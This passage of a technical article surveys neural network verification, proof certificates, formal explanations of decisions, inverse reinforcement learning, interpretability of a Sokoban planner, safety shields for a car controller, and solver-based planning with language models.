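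One way past the barrier is to tighten the relaxation of a single neuron by using its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.5. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) replaces the upper side of the triangle with z ≤ x₁ and z ≤ x₂, which forces the output to be 0 here. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but the verifier can quickly find one that the current solution violates, so it can add them only as needed. In the paper's tests, a fast version of this method verified more cases than the strongest method restricted to triangles.

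This improvement does not help with the two-neuron example, because each neuron has only one input. Relaxing both neurons together would recover z₁ = z₂ and so give the exact answer. Splitting also works, but it adds cases to check. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines fast linear bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that remove relaxed solutions without removing real ones.

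### A proof tree for a network

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the auditor has to trust a large program that does a lot of rounded arithmetic. Under the competition's rules, if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, so an incorrect "holds" can pass unless another tool finds the failure. To expose such errors, one 2025 benchmark includes only cases that have a counterexample, some deliberately hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

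A proof removes the need to trust the tool. For networks with ReLU neurons, it can take the form of a tree. Each branching point splits one neuron into its on and off cases, and at each leaf the remaining linear constraints contradict one another. By Farkas' lemma, a list of multipliers is enough to prove each contradiction. The proof that the two-neuron network never outputs 0.1 or more has two leaves, and every multiplier is 1:

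| Leaf | Constraints to add | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons on (x ≥ 0) | z₁ ≤ x; −z₂ ≤ −x; z₂ − z₁ ≤ −0.1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |
| Neurons off (x ≤ 0) | z₁ ≤ 0; −z₂ ≤ 0; z₂ − z₁ ≤ −0.1 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

A checker confirms that the branches cover every case and adds up the rows at each leaf. It doesn't need to choose a split or solve an LP.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. To their knowledge, no earlier network verifier could produce such proofs. On ACAS Xu, recording the proof added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking it was usually much faster than the original verification.

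Real proofs also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier learns as it runs. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its weighted sum is at most 5 too, even if the earlier bound was 7. Such lemmas save splits, but the verifier stores every one in case the proof needs it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) traces which lemmas each contradiction uses and deletes the rest. It then looks for contradictions that would still hold with weaker bounds. In its toy network, a leaf is contradictory if a certain sum is negative, and that sum is −2. Replacing one learned bound with the weaker original raises the sum to −1, which is still negative, so the proof no longer needs that lemma.

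The table shows the averages for their best-performing version. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size, before and after | Seconds to check, before and after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | +8% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | +20% |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | +10% |
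| A network with other nonlinear steps | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1% |

For the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took longer than verifying the networks (1,633 seconds against 1,278), because each leaf was easy to check but there were tens of thousands of them. Memory was a more serious limit. On 180 ACAS Xu questions, the original program ran out of memory 57 times and proved 82 properties. The best-performing version ran out 20 times and proved 96. A simpler version that only deletes unused lemmas never ran out of memory and proved 107, so on hard problems most of the benefit came from the step that takes the least computation.

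The checker can also have bugs, and Marabou's original one used rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system that can both run a program and prove theorems about it. They proved that the checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, that each split covers all cases, and that each permitted type of lemma is valid. They left combining these results into a proof of the whole checker for future work. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds on average, while the original took 0.05 seconds. The researchers attribute much of this difference to data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove.

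*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) verifies a model of the algorithm that the verifier VERAPAK uses to divide up the input space. This gives assurance about one component before it runs, whereas a proof tree covers one result, however the verifier reached it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) aims to shorten proofs. It first proves the property for a simplified network, then proves that the simplified network's outputs include every output the original could produce. Without the second proof, the first would be no evidence about the original network.

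### Why a conflict between neurons explains little

Once the network is a set of constraints, a solver can extract an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS) from a proved property, as it did for the impossible requests to the hospital robot. Suppose a car's network brakes in some situation, and the auditor asks why it didn't continue. Adding the requirement "do not brake" makes the constraints infeasible. The IIS might then contain the weighted sum of neuron 14 in the second layer, the "on" case of neuron 31 in the fourth, and forty similar constraints.

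A solver can use such a list to narrow its search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a design that turns a proof that certain on and off cases conflict into a rule that at least one of them must be false. The verifier can then skip every later branch that combines them. The paper proves the design sound and outlines experiments to test it.

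The same list gives a person nothing to act on. The battery limit in the robot's conflict had an obvious meaning, and the hospital could relax it by buying a larger battery. Neuron 31 may have no meaning outside the network, and nobody can relax its equation. Without the equation, the neuron could output any number, and the constraints would no longer describe a real car.

The conflict also depends on details that don't affect behaviour. An engineer could replace a neuron with two identical copies and halve the weights on their outputs. The car would brake in the same situations, but a conflict that contained the original neuron could now contain both copies.

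### Minimal sufficient reasons

A more useful method keeps all the network's constraints and lets the solver drop only facts about the input. Suppose the car receives an obstacle signal a from the camera, another obstacle signal b from the radar, and a signal c from the driver to override them, each between 0 and 1. The car brakes whenever a + b − c is above 0, so it brakes when a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. To test whether some of these facts were enough to make it brake, the auditor holds them fixed, lets the other signals vary, and looks for values that would prevent braking.

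| Facts kept | Worst values of the rest | a + b − c | Does the car always brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | c = 1 | 1 | Yes |
| a = 1, c = 0 | b = 0 | 1 | Yes |
| b = 1, c = 0 | a = 0 | 1 | Yes |
| a = 1 | b = 0, c = 1 | 0 | No |
| b = 1 | a = 0, c = 1 | 0 | No |
| c = 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | No |

Any two of the facts are enough to guarantee the decision, but one alone is not. Each pair is a minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and no longer does if any fact is removed from the set. A minimal sufficient reason is an IIS in which only the input facts count as members.

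The deletion filter finds such a reason in the usual way. If it tries to drop the camera signal first, it succeeds, because the radar and the absence of an override are enough. It must then keep both, so it returns b = 1 and c = 0. An investigator who sees only this reason might conclude that the camera played no part. If the filter had tried to drop the radar first, it would have left that out instead. The three reasons are equally short, so asking for the smallest doesn't help choose between them.

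The full set of reasons is more informative because it shows that no single fact was necessary for braking, since no fact appears in all three. A change that stops the car from braking has to break every reason, which means altering at least two of the three inputs. These changes are related to the reasons in the same way that the robot's minimal repairs were related to its conflicts.

Each reason also depends on the values that the freed inputs may take. If the override signal could reach 2, the camera and radar together would no longer be enough, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the camera and radar always agreed, either one would be enough by itself, because a = 1 would imply b = 1. An auditor who lets every input vary freely includes combinations that may never occur on a road, which can make the reasons longer than necessary. To rule out those combinations, the auditor must declare a model of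 the inputs.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed reasons of this kind with general-purpose solvers in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019). Researchers often call these reasons "abductive explanations". Bassan and Katz, in *Towards Formal XAI* (2023), used a neural network verifier for the tests. They also grouped inputs into bundles, since a patch of an image is easier to understand than a list of pixels.

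The filter needs one verification for each input, so a small image with 784 pixels takes 784 verifications. Any of these may time out and leave an unnecessary fact in the reason. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by looking for a sufficient reason in a smaller network, built so that any reason sufficient there is also sufficient in the original.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, the number of facts grows with the number of steps. But the steps also constrain one another, since a robot that moves forward can't see an unrelated scene a moment later. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses these constraints to narrow the search for reasons behind several consecutive decisions, and tests the method on navigation tasks.

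### The networks that verifiers work on

The 2025 competition had seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. Tool developers and outside groups proposed the benchmarks. A selection shows the range of networks they put forward, though a network's presence here does not mean that any tool verified it:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
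| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The lattice networks are large but have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small regions. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons may never switch between on and off. The vision transformers use the type of network behind most language models. They are tiny, but all their input pixels can change at once and their calculations are more complicated. To make them easier to verify, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced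 one standard component. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The competition ran again in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's goal as an objective comparison of how well current methods scale and how fast they run.

Marzari and colleagues find that the most mature methods for learned policies check a single decision. Their comparison used fully connected ReLU networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Methods based on fast bounds increasingly outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

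Some tools also map the inputs on which a policy fails, so engineers know where to retrain it. An exact map for one aircraft collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds without including any safe inputs. Another found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, but 0.06% of its answer was wrong. An engineer collecting training data may well prefer the fastest map. A regulator who needs to know that a region is safe can't use either approximation, since both miss part of the unsafe region.

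### From one decision to many

A policy can choose a permitted action in every situation the auditor checked and still end in a collision, because small errors add up over time. To prove that a collision never happens, the verifier also needs a model of how the world responds to each action. It then calculates which states are reachable after one step, after two, and so on.

Errors in the relaxation can grow at every step. Suppose a controller adds the output of the two-neuron network to a robot's position, which starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The true output is always 0, so the robot never moves. For positions between −r and r, the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to r/2 in either direction. If the verifier keeps only a range for the position and adds a range for the output, its bound on the position grows from 1 to 1.5 after one step, 2.25 after two and about 58 after ten. It would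 then report possible collisions far from any place the robot could reach. Splitting the range at 0 would remove the error, but a realistic controller may need new splits at every step.

Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main limit on multi-step verification and note that the field lacks standardized benchmarks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an organized comparison of tools for networks that control physical systems, a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. With barrier and Lyapunov functions, an auditor doesn't have to follow the robot step by step, but when the function is itself a neural network, the auditor has to verify that network too.

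Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. A verifier has to cover every internal state that a real history could produce. If it also includes states that no history could produce, it may report failures that can't happen.

### The distance to language models

Even a small language model, with a billion parameters, is more than 13,000 times the size of the vision transformers in the 2025 competition. Attention is also a problem, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and turns scores into proportions, so a transformer's behaviour doesn't divide into linear pieces as a ReLU network's does. Verifiers can bound these operations approximately, but Marzari and colleagues consider existing methods unable to scale to such models or to represent faithfully how they use long histories.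 They leave verifying transformer policies as an open problem.

Properties of text are also hard to state as limits on numbers. The competition's sentence benchmark covers two safety tasks, one of which is recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers. The benchmark then defines a box around those lists and tests whether a small separate network classifies every point in the box correctly.

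A proof therefore covers the small classifier but not the language model. The box also only approximates the set of sentences with this meaning. Some points in it may not correspond to any sentence, and an unusual rewording may fall outside it. Even with a valid certificate, the classifier could fail on a question that any reader would recognize as the same.

### Behaviour and aims

For networks that these methods can handle, a certificate proves that the outputs have a stated property for every input in a stated range. Suppose the hospital robot's planner were such a network, and an auditor tried to prove that its plan never exceeds the battery limit when the battery holds 11, 12 or 13 units. The proof would succeed for both the planner that keeps one unit in reserve and the planner that repeats its usual schedule.

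The auditor could tell them apart by checking another property, such as whether the plan changes when the battery grows from 12 units to 13. But no property of the plans alone can identify the network's objective, because different objectives can have the same best plan. The robot's best plan under its original limits is the same whether a delivery is worth 4 or 5.5, so a proof that the network always outputs that plan would be equally consistent with both values.

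## Objectives and constraints that are not written down

A proof about a network's outputs leaves its objective open, which is part of a general argument against using a solver's evidence to explain a learned planner:

1. A diagnostic is a statement about a model, meaning the objective and constraints that someone gave the solver.
2. A learned planner did not compute its choice from that model.
3. An explanation of a planner's choice has to describe what produced the choice.
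4. So a diagnostic may justify the plan, but it does not explain the planner.

The robot's shadow prices fit this description, since the bound they prove does not depend on where the plan came from.

### Objections to the argument

An auditor can write the planner's neural network itself as constraints, so that the diagnostics describe the planner, but this gains little. The conflicts are then between neurons, which mean nothing to ward staff, and the auditor supplies any objective in the program, such as finding an input that causes a collision.

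A learned planner may have computed its choice from the declared model, since a network trained on a solver's answers, or on a reward equal to the declared objective, might have learned to do a similar calculation. Good results don't establish this, because a planner that repeats its usual schedule is also right whenever that schedule is best. Researchers have to look inside each network to find out, and the results are mixed in the networks they have examined most closely.

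The most serious objection is that an explanation need not describe the mechanism. If a planner's choices always match the best plan under some model, that model predicts what the planner will do and what would change its choices. That may be enough for an auditor who has to approve a planner for a year. But the hospital's declared model doesn't fit, because the robot's proposal isn't the best plan under that model. The auditor would have to infer a better-fitting model from the robot's behaviour.

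### Working backwards from a plan

Inverse optimization starts from a plan and looks for objectives or constraints that would make it the best one. Suppose the auditor knows the battery and hour limits but not the value p of a delivery or q of a collection, and sees the robot make two deliveries and three collections. By strong duality, this plan is best exactly when there are nonnegative prices u and v with

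3u + v ≥ p, 2u + 2v ≥ q, and 12u + 8v = 2p + 3q.

The equation sets the duality gap to zero. All three conditions are linear in the unknowns, so finding values that fit is a linear program (LP). Both errands are in the plan, so complementary slackness turns the inequalities into equalities, which gives p/q = (3u + v)/(2u + 2v). This ratio is 1/2 when only hours have a nonzero shadow price and 3/2 when only the battery does. Any pair of values with a ratio from 1/2 to 3/2 fits the plan, including the hospital's 5 and 4, but also 3 and 5.

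If neither deliveries nor collections can have negative value, the proposal of three deliveries and one collection is a best plan only when both are worth zero, which makes every plan equally good. Averaging the plan of four deliveries and no collections with the plan of two deliveries and three collections gives three deliveries and one and a half collections. If collections are worth anything, this average is worth more than the proposal, so at least one of the two plans must be as well. If only deliveries are worth anything, the plan of four deliveries is better than the proposal.

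So either the proposal is a mistake or the robot is working under different limits. If errands can't be split and the robot must keep one battery unit in reserve, the proposal is best whenever a delivery is worth at least as much as a collection. But the proposal also fits another pair of hidden rules, which require at least one collection and allow at most four trips. A single observation can't distinguish a mistake from either set of rules. Changing the battery helps, as the table shows for a delivery worth 5 and a collection worth 4, with deliveries listed first.

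| Battery units | Keeps one unit back | At least one collection, at most four trips | Repeats its schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 13 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 (breaks the limit) |

Two more observations are enough here only because the table has three candidates. An auditor who allows any hidden rule can always invent one that permits the recorded plans and no others, but such a rule is no help in predicting anything about a new battery.

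### Learning values from imperfect planners

An auditor who treats the proposal as a mistake can still learn from it, given some idea of how large the mistake is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a declared limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best. For each demonstrator, the method keeps every reward for which some dual solution proves a gap within that limit. The feasible reward set is the intersection of the results for all demonstrators.

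In the example of the robot's day, let the values of a delivery and a collection add up to 9 to fix the scale. If the proposal is at most 3 below the best plan, comparing it with the corner plans puts the value of a delivery between 5 and 6. Now suppose a second planner makes one delivery and three collections, a plan worth 17, and is at most 5 below the best. Then a delivery can be worth at most 5, so a delivery must be worth 5 and a collection 4. The two poor plans together determine the values exactly, while the best plan alone would have allowed any delivery value from 3 to 5.4. Kim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the right set of rewards can be recovered from demonstrators with suitable coverage even though none of them is close to optimal.

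The method relies on the declared limits being right:

| Declared shortfall of the proposal | Delivery values that fit |
|---|---|
| at most 3 (correct) | 5 to 6 |
| at most 2 | 5.33 to 5.5 |
| at most 1.5 | none |

The middle row is the dangerous one because it gives the narrowest range, which excludes the true value of 5, and nothing warns the auditor. The error becomes visible only when the declared limit is tight enough to leave no values. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude a reward they want to recover.

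They also show that popular alternatives can fail even with good data. Methods that look for the single most likely reward tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their habitual mistakes. For two such methods, Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which the error stays above a fixed amount, even though their own method's guaranteed error can be made as small as desired. However, their method never rules out a reward that is the same everywhere, because such a reward makes all behaviour optimal. The auditor therefore needs another criterion to avoid selecting it.

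A range of possible values may be precise enough for the decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. With delivery values from 5 to 6, making two deliveries and three collections could lose up to 3, while making four deliveries could lose at most 2, so four deliveries is the safer choice. If further evidence narrowed the range to between 5 and 5.4, two deliveries and three collections would be best throughout, and the remaining uncertainty wouldn't affect the choice.

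### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to agents that act step by step. Dong classifies it as a form of inverse optimization, with reward weights as the unknowns and Bellman inequalities among the constraints. But here some of the ambiguity remains no matter how much behaviour the auditor observes.

Consider the robot with two wards and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives its original rewards and a second set.

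| Step | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in ward A | 1 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Work in ward B | 2 | 1 |

With either set of rewards, moving at once is worth 18 and staying in A forever is worth 10, so the robot moves. It moves under the original rewards because the reward is higher in ward B, but under the altered ones the reward is the same in both wards and the robot moves because it is rewarded for the move itself.

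The altered rewards come from a formula known as potential-based shaping:

new reward = old reward + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ at the next state

Here Φ can be any bounded function of the state, and in the example it is 0 in A and −10 in B. Shaping adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the long-run value of every action in state s, so it never changes the differences between actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out a theorem for agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value. For these agents, two bounded rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping. In the example, a robot that follows this rule moves with a probability of about 0.57 under both sets of rewards.

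In a dual certificate, the two sets of rewards give the same reduced costs but different dual prices. Under either set, an exact optimizer would lose 0.8 by staying for one step, but the value of being in ward B is 20 under one and 10 under the other.

The difference matters as soon as the environment changes. If someone locks the door between the wards, an attempt to move leaves the robot in A. Under the original rewards, the best policy is then to stay and collect 1 per step, while under the altered rewards it is to push against the locked door forever and collect 9 per step. The auditor could not have determined from records of normal days which robot the hospital had.

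Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Economists who study the same problem specify the reward of one action in each state, which Kang calls an anchor. If the hospital knows that staying in A is worth 1 and working in B is worth 2, then Φ must be 0 in both wards and the reward for moving must be 0. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn the split between reward and shaping instead. Kang finds that it works only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

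The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the decision rule are known. Lazzati and Metelli list the rewards that fit the same behaviour under different assumptions about the agent, and the differences can be large. Suppose a robot moves 57% of the time. If it follows the exponential rule, moving must be worth 0.30 more than staying. If it is an exact optimizer, the two must be worth the same, because an optimizer would always choose the better action. If it is only close to optimal, a range of differences fits. If the robot always moves, no finite reward fits the exponential rule. The reward an auditor recovers from behaviour therefore depends partly on the rule the auditor chooses.

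### Plans inside a Sokoban network

If a network's behaviour is consistent with more than one objective, an auditor can look for the objective in the network's internal activity. Two 2025 studies of networks that play Sokoban have taken this approach furthest. The networks in both studies have three layers, each with 32 grids called channels. Each grid has one position for every square of the board, and the network updates all the grids three times before every move.

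Bush and colleagues measured how reliably their linear probes could steer the agent. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. To change the plan, they added the direction in activity space that a probe associates with "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step at the start of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the longer route in 90% to 99% of the first set and 56% to 81% of the second, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time or less on average.

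*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found that much of the plan could be read without probes. In certain channels, high activity at a square means that a box there will be pushed in the channel's direction, such as right or down. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

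The paper also compares channels with probes as ways to force a different next move. Altering the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and intervening along the box probes succeeded 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The paper concludes that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That is a little too strong, given how often Bush and colleagues steered an agent with probes. A fairer reading is that a probe mixes channels that drive the behaviour with others that don't. An auditor can use either kind of channel to predict where the box will go, but needs to separate them to find out what causes it to go there.

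### A preference with no stored cost

The researchers then worked out how the network builds its plan. Small patterns of weights, called kernels, extend a path one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a blocked path and erases it. When a box has two possible paths, the directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

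Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every step, and the agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects first. The researchers found no sign, in the activity that selects the path, that the network stores and compares the paths' lengths or penalties.

The researchers tested this on a level with two routes, of 13 and 7 squares. They filled in most of both routes in the network's initial state, leaving two squares to complete on each. The network chose the 13-square route, whose activity was stronger when it arrived. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one. The choice depended on how much of each route remained to be built. The network may still represent length elsewhere, since the researchers think its separate estimate of future reward probably counts the active squares. But that estimate doesn't determine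 the route.

In Sokoban, the shadow price of a wall would be the number of steps, if any, that removing it takes off the best solution. A solver with the rules of the game could calculate this number. An auditor can also remove the wall and see how many fewer steps the network takes. Both figures are useful, but as far as anyone has found, the network stores neither. The negative activity at a wall marks a move as impossible and does not measure how many steps the wall adds.

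An auditor also can't test the trained network by varying the step penalty, because the network doesn't take it as an input. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 would change a declared model's shadow prices, but the network's moves would stay the same until someone retrained it. The researchers could change its behaviour by multiplying certain kernels by 1.2, which let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. This is a kind of sensitivity analysis, but it measures the effect of weights that don't correspond to any constraint of the puzzle.

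These findings suggest that the learned planner computes its choice from only part of the declared model. The network represents where each push would take a box, and it gives up paths that run into walls. So if an auditor uses a conflict between constraints to explain why a box didn't go straight to its target, the explanation may resemble what happened inside the network. An explanation based on the penalty for extra steps would describe a comparison that the network doesn't make.

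The evidence comes from one game and one type of network, though the researchers found the same main structures in four more networks they trained separately. They still can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan needlessly.

### Explaining with a substitute model

Another approach is to leave the network alone and learn a simple model of the task in terms the user understands. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and a classifier learns to recognize each one. The user then proposes an alternative plan, and the system explains why it would fail or cost more.

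If an action in the alternative plan fails, the system lists the concepts that were absent at that moment, since the action might require any of them. It then samples nearby situations and crosses off any listed concept that is absent when the action works. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this produces the explanation that the character can't move left because that action requires there to be no skull on the left. If the alternative plan works but its cost is too high, the system looks for concepts that always come with a high cost. In one example, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

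The classifiers make errors, so the real system tracks a probability for each concept instead of ruling it out immediately. It found the right explanation in every test, although in one case it gave that explanation a probability of only 0.51. The missing concept was so common that seeing it whenever the action worked was weak evidence that the action required it.

People found these explanations useful. In a version of Sokoban where the player has to turn on a switch before pushing a box, participants who received them finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who were shown highlighted regions of the screen instead. The comparison excludes 12 of 60 responses because those participants didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

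All of this concerns how faithful the substitute is to the task. Sreedharan and colleagues say they take no position on how the agent reaches its decisions and assume only that its method is sound for its own model of the task. Their explanations therefore justify the agent's decisions in the user's vocabulary, and the same explanations would fit both a robot that keeps one battery unit in reserve and a robot that repeats its schedule.

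A learned planner may not meet the assumption of soundness. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could switch to the user's alternative if that turns out to be better.

Some substitutes, such as local surrogates fitted to a planner's outputs, imitate the planner instead of the task. Their fidelity is the share of sampled cases in which they give the same answer as the planner. High fidelity supports predictions for similar cases, but even a perfect score at 12 battery units would not show which of the two possible mechanisms the robot uses.

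### When the declared model is wrong

So far the declared model has described the task correctly, and the question has been whether the planner uses it. The model can also be wrong, and a proof will not reveal this. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) reports a clear example, found while verifying networks that drive a simulated car on a highway.

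Their proof covers a car in a single lane with one other car, for a trip of any length. When the other car is in front, the main condition is that the controlled car can always stop behind it, even if the other car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car reacts late and brakes weakly. The controller may let the car accelerate or keep its speed only if the condition will still hold at the controller's next decision. Otherwise it must brake.

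According to the written specification, the "brake" action slows the car down. In the simulator supplied with the networks, the same action lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate controller then moved the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" set the target to 15 and the car sped up. The proof was correct, but it applied only to the written specification, so a network certified against it could have chosen "brake" and still accelerated into the car ahead.

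Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct acceleration and braking and trained a new network. Verification found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs, which the researchers used to produce 538 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. Braking could have prevented all of them. The simulated drivers rarely braked hard, so the network had little need to learn how to respond. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

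A second network, trained with more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but verification found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations starting there produced thousands of crashes. In 221 of these cases, the car crashed even if it braked as the proof required. These particular crashes happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse to follow the motion accurately, and they disappeared with finer steps.

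The proof and the simulator thus corrected each other. Prebet and colleagues treated the written model as right whenever the two disagreed, and had an official specification to support this. They acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong, or no such specification may exist. The same problem affects every certificate stated in terms of a declared model. If a delivery really uses 4 battery units instead of 3, the robot's proposal needs 14 units and will strand the robot, however small the proposal's proven gap.

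### Building the constraints into the planner

One could argue that engineers should build planners with explicit constraints instead of auditing opaque ones afterwards. Feasibility layers do this for power grids, and Prebet and colleagues tested two versions for the car. A monitor checks each action against the proven condition and replaces an unsafe one with braking. A shield instead picks the network's most probable action among those that meet the condition. With either one, the network that had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs had no crashes.

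This makes the second premise false for the limits. If the shield blocks "accelerate", the condition it applied helped cause the car to do something else, so citing that condition explains the action as well as justifying it.

The layer still depends on its model of the world. A shield of this kind normally switches off when its surroundings don't behave as the model predicts. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have disabled the shield in most situations, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the car was still in a state from which it could avoid a crash. Even with this looser check, they had to widen the permitted speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the stated range.

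The layer also leaves the choice among permitted actions to the network. The monitor and the shield earned the same reward when the car in front braked, but the shield let the car hold its speed in 6.3% of steps and the monitor never did. The declared constraints do not explain which safe action the network rates highest. The layer also does not reveal an undeclared limit that is stricter than the declared one. A layer that enforced the robot's limits of 12 battery units and 8 hours would pass three deliveries and one collection unchanged, so the auditor would learn nothing about the unit in reserve.

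Engineers can go further and let a network supply only the numbers, such as the value of each errand, while a solver computes the plan. The solver's diagnostics then explain the last step completely, because the plan came from the optimization model it solved. But how the network produced its numbers is as obscure as before. If the network values a delivery at 7 and a collection at 4, the solver will choose four deliveries and prove that plan optimal with a gap of zero, even though it is 2 below the best plan by the hospital's own values.

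## Language-model planners and the two translations

When a network supplies only the value of each errand, people still have to write the constraints. A language model can write those too. In the usual design, a user describes a planning problem in ordinary language and a language model turns the description into constraints. A solver then finds a plan or proves that none exists, and a language model reports the result.

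Suppose a ward manager describes the robot's day in an email. The language model writes the battery and hours limits as inequalities. The solver returns two deliveries and three collections, with dual values of 1.5 and 0.5, and the language model replies that no other plan is worth more. The dual values prove that no plan within those inequalities is worth more than 22. They don't prove that the inequalities match the email or that the reply matches the solver's output, so an auditor has to check those two translations separately.

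In other systems, the language model writes the plan itself and a separate step checks it. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a trip into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions. A language model proposes options for each part, and a coordination step checks shared limits such as the budget. This design still depends on translating the request, because a language model extracts the limits from the user's text. It also stops after a fixed number of rounds, so failure to find a plan doesn't prove that the trip is impossible.

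### Travel plans from a solver

The solver-based design had an early success on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States. When the benchmark appeared, the best language model, GPT-4, produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, found that the newer o1-preview reached only 10%, even when given all the necessary information. They therefore used language models to translate the requests and left the planning to Z3, an SMT solver. They gave the language model three worked examples of turning a request into written steps and the steps into code. The best version satisfied every constraint for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests.

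Given enough time, Z3 finds a plan whenever the constraints it receives allow one, so the remaining failures must have come from the translation or the 30-minute time limit. The benchmark could expose translation errors because it has its own constraints to check the finished plan against, while an ordinary user has only the email.

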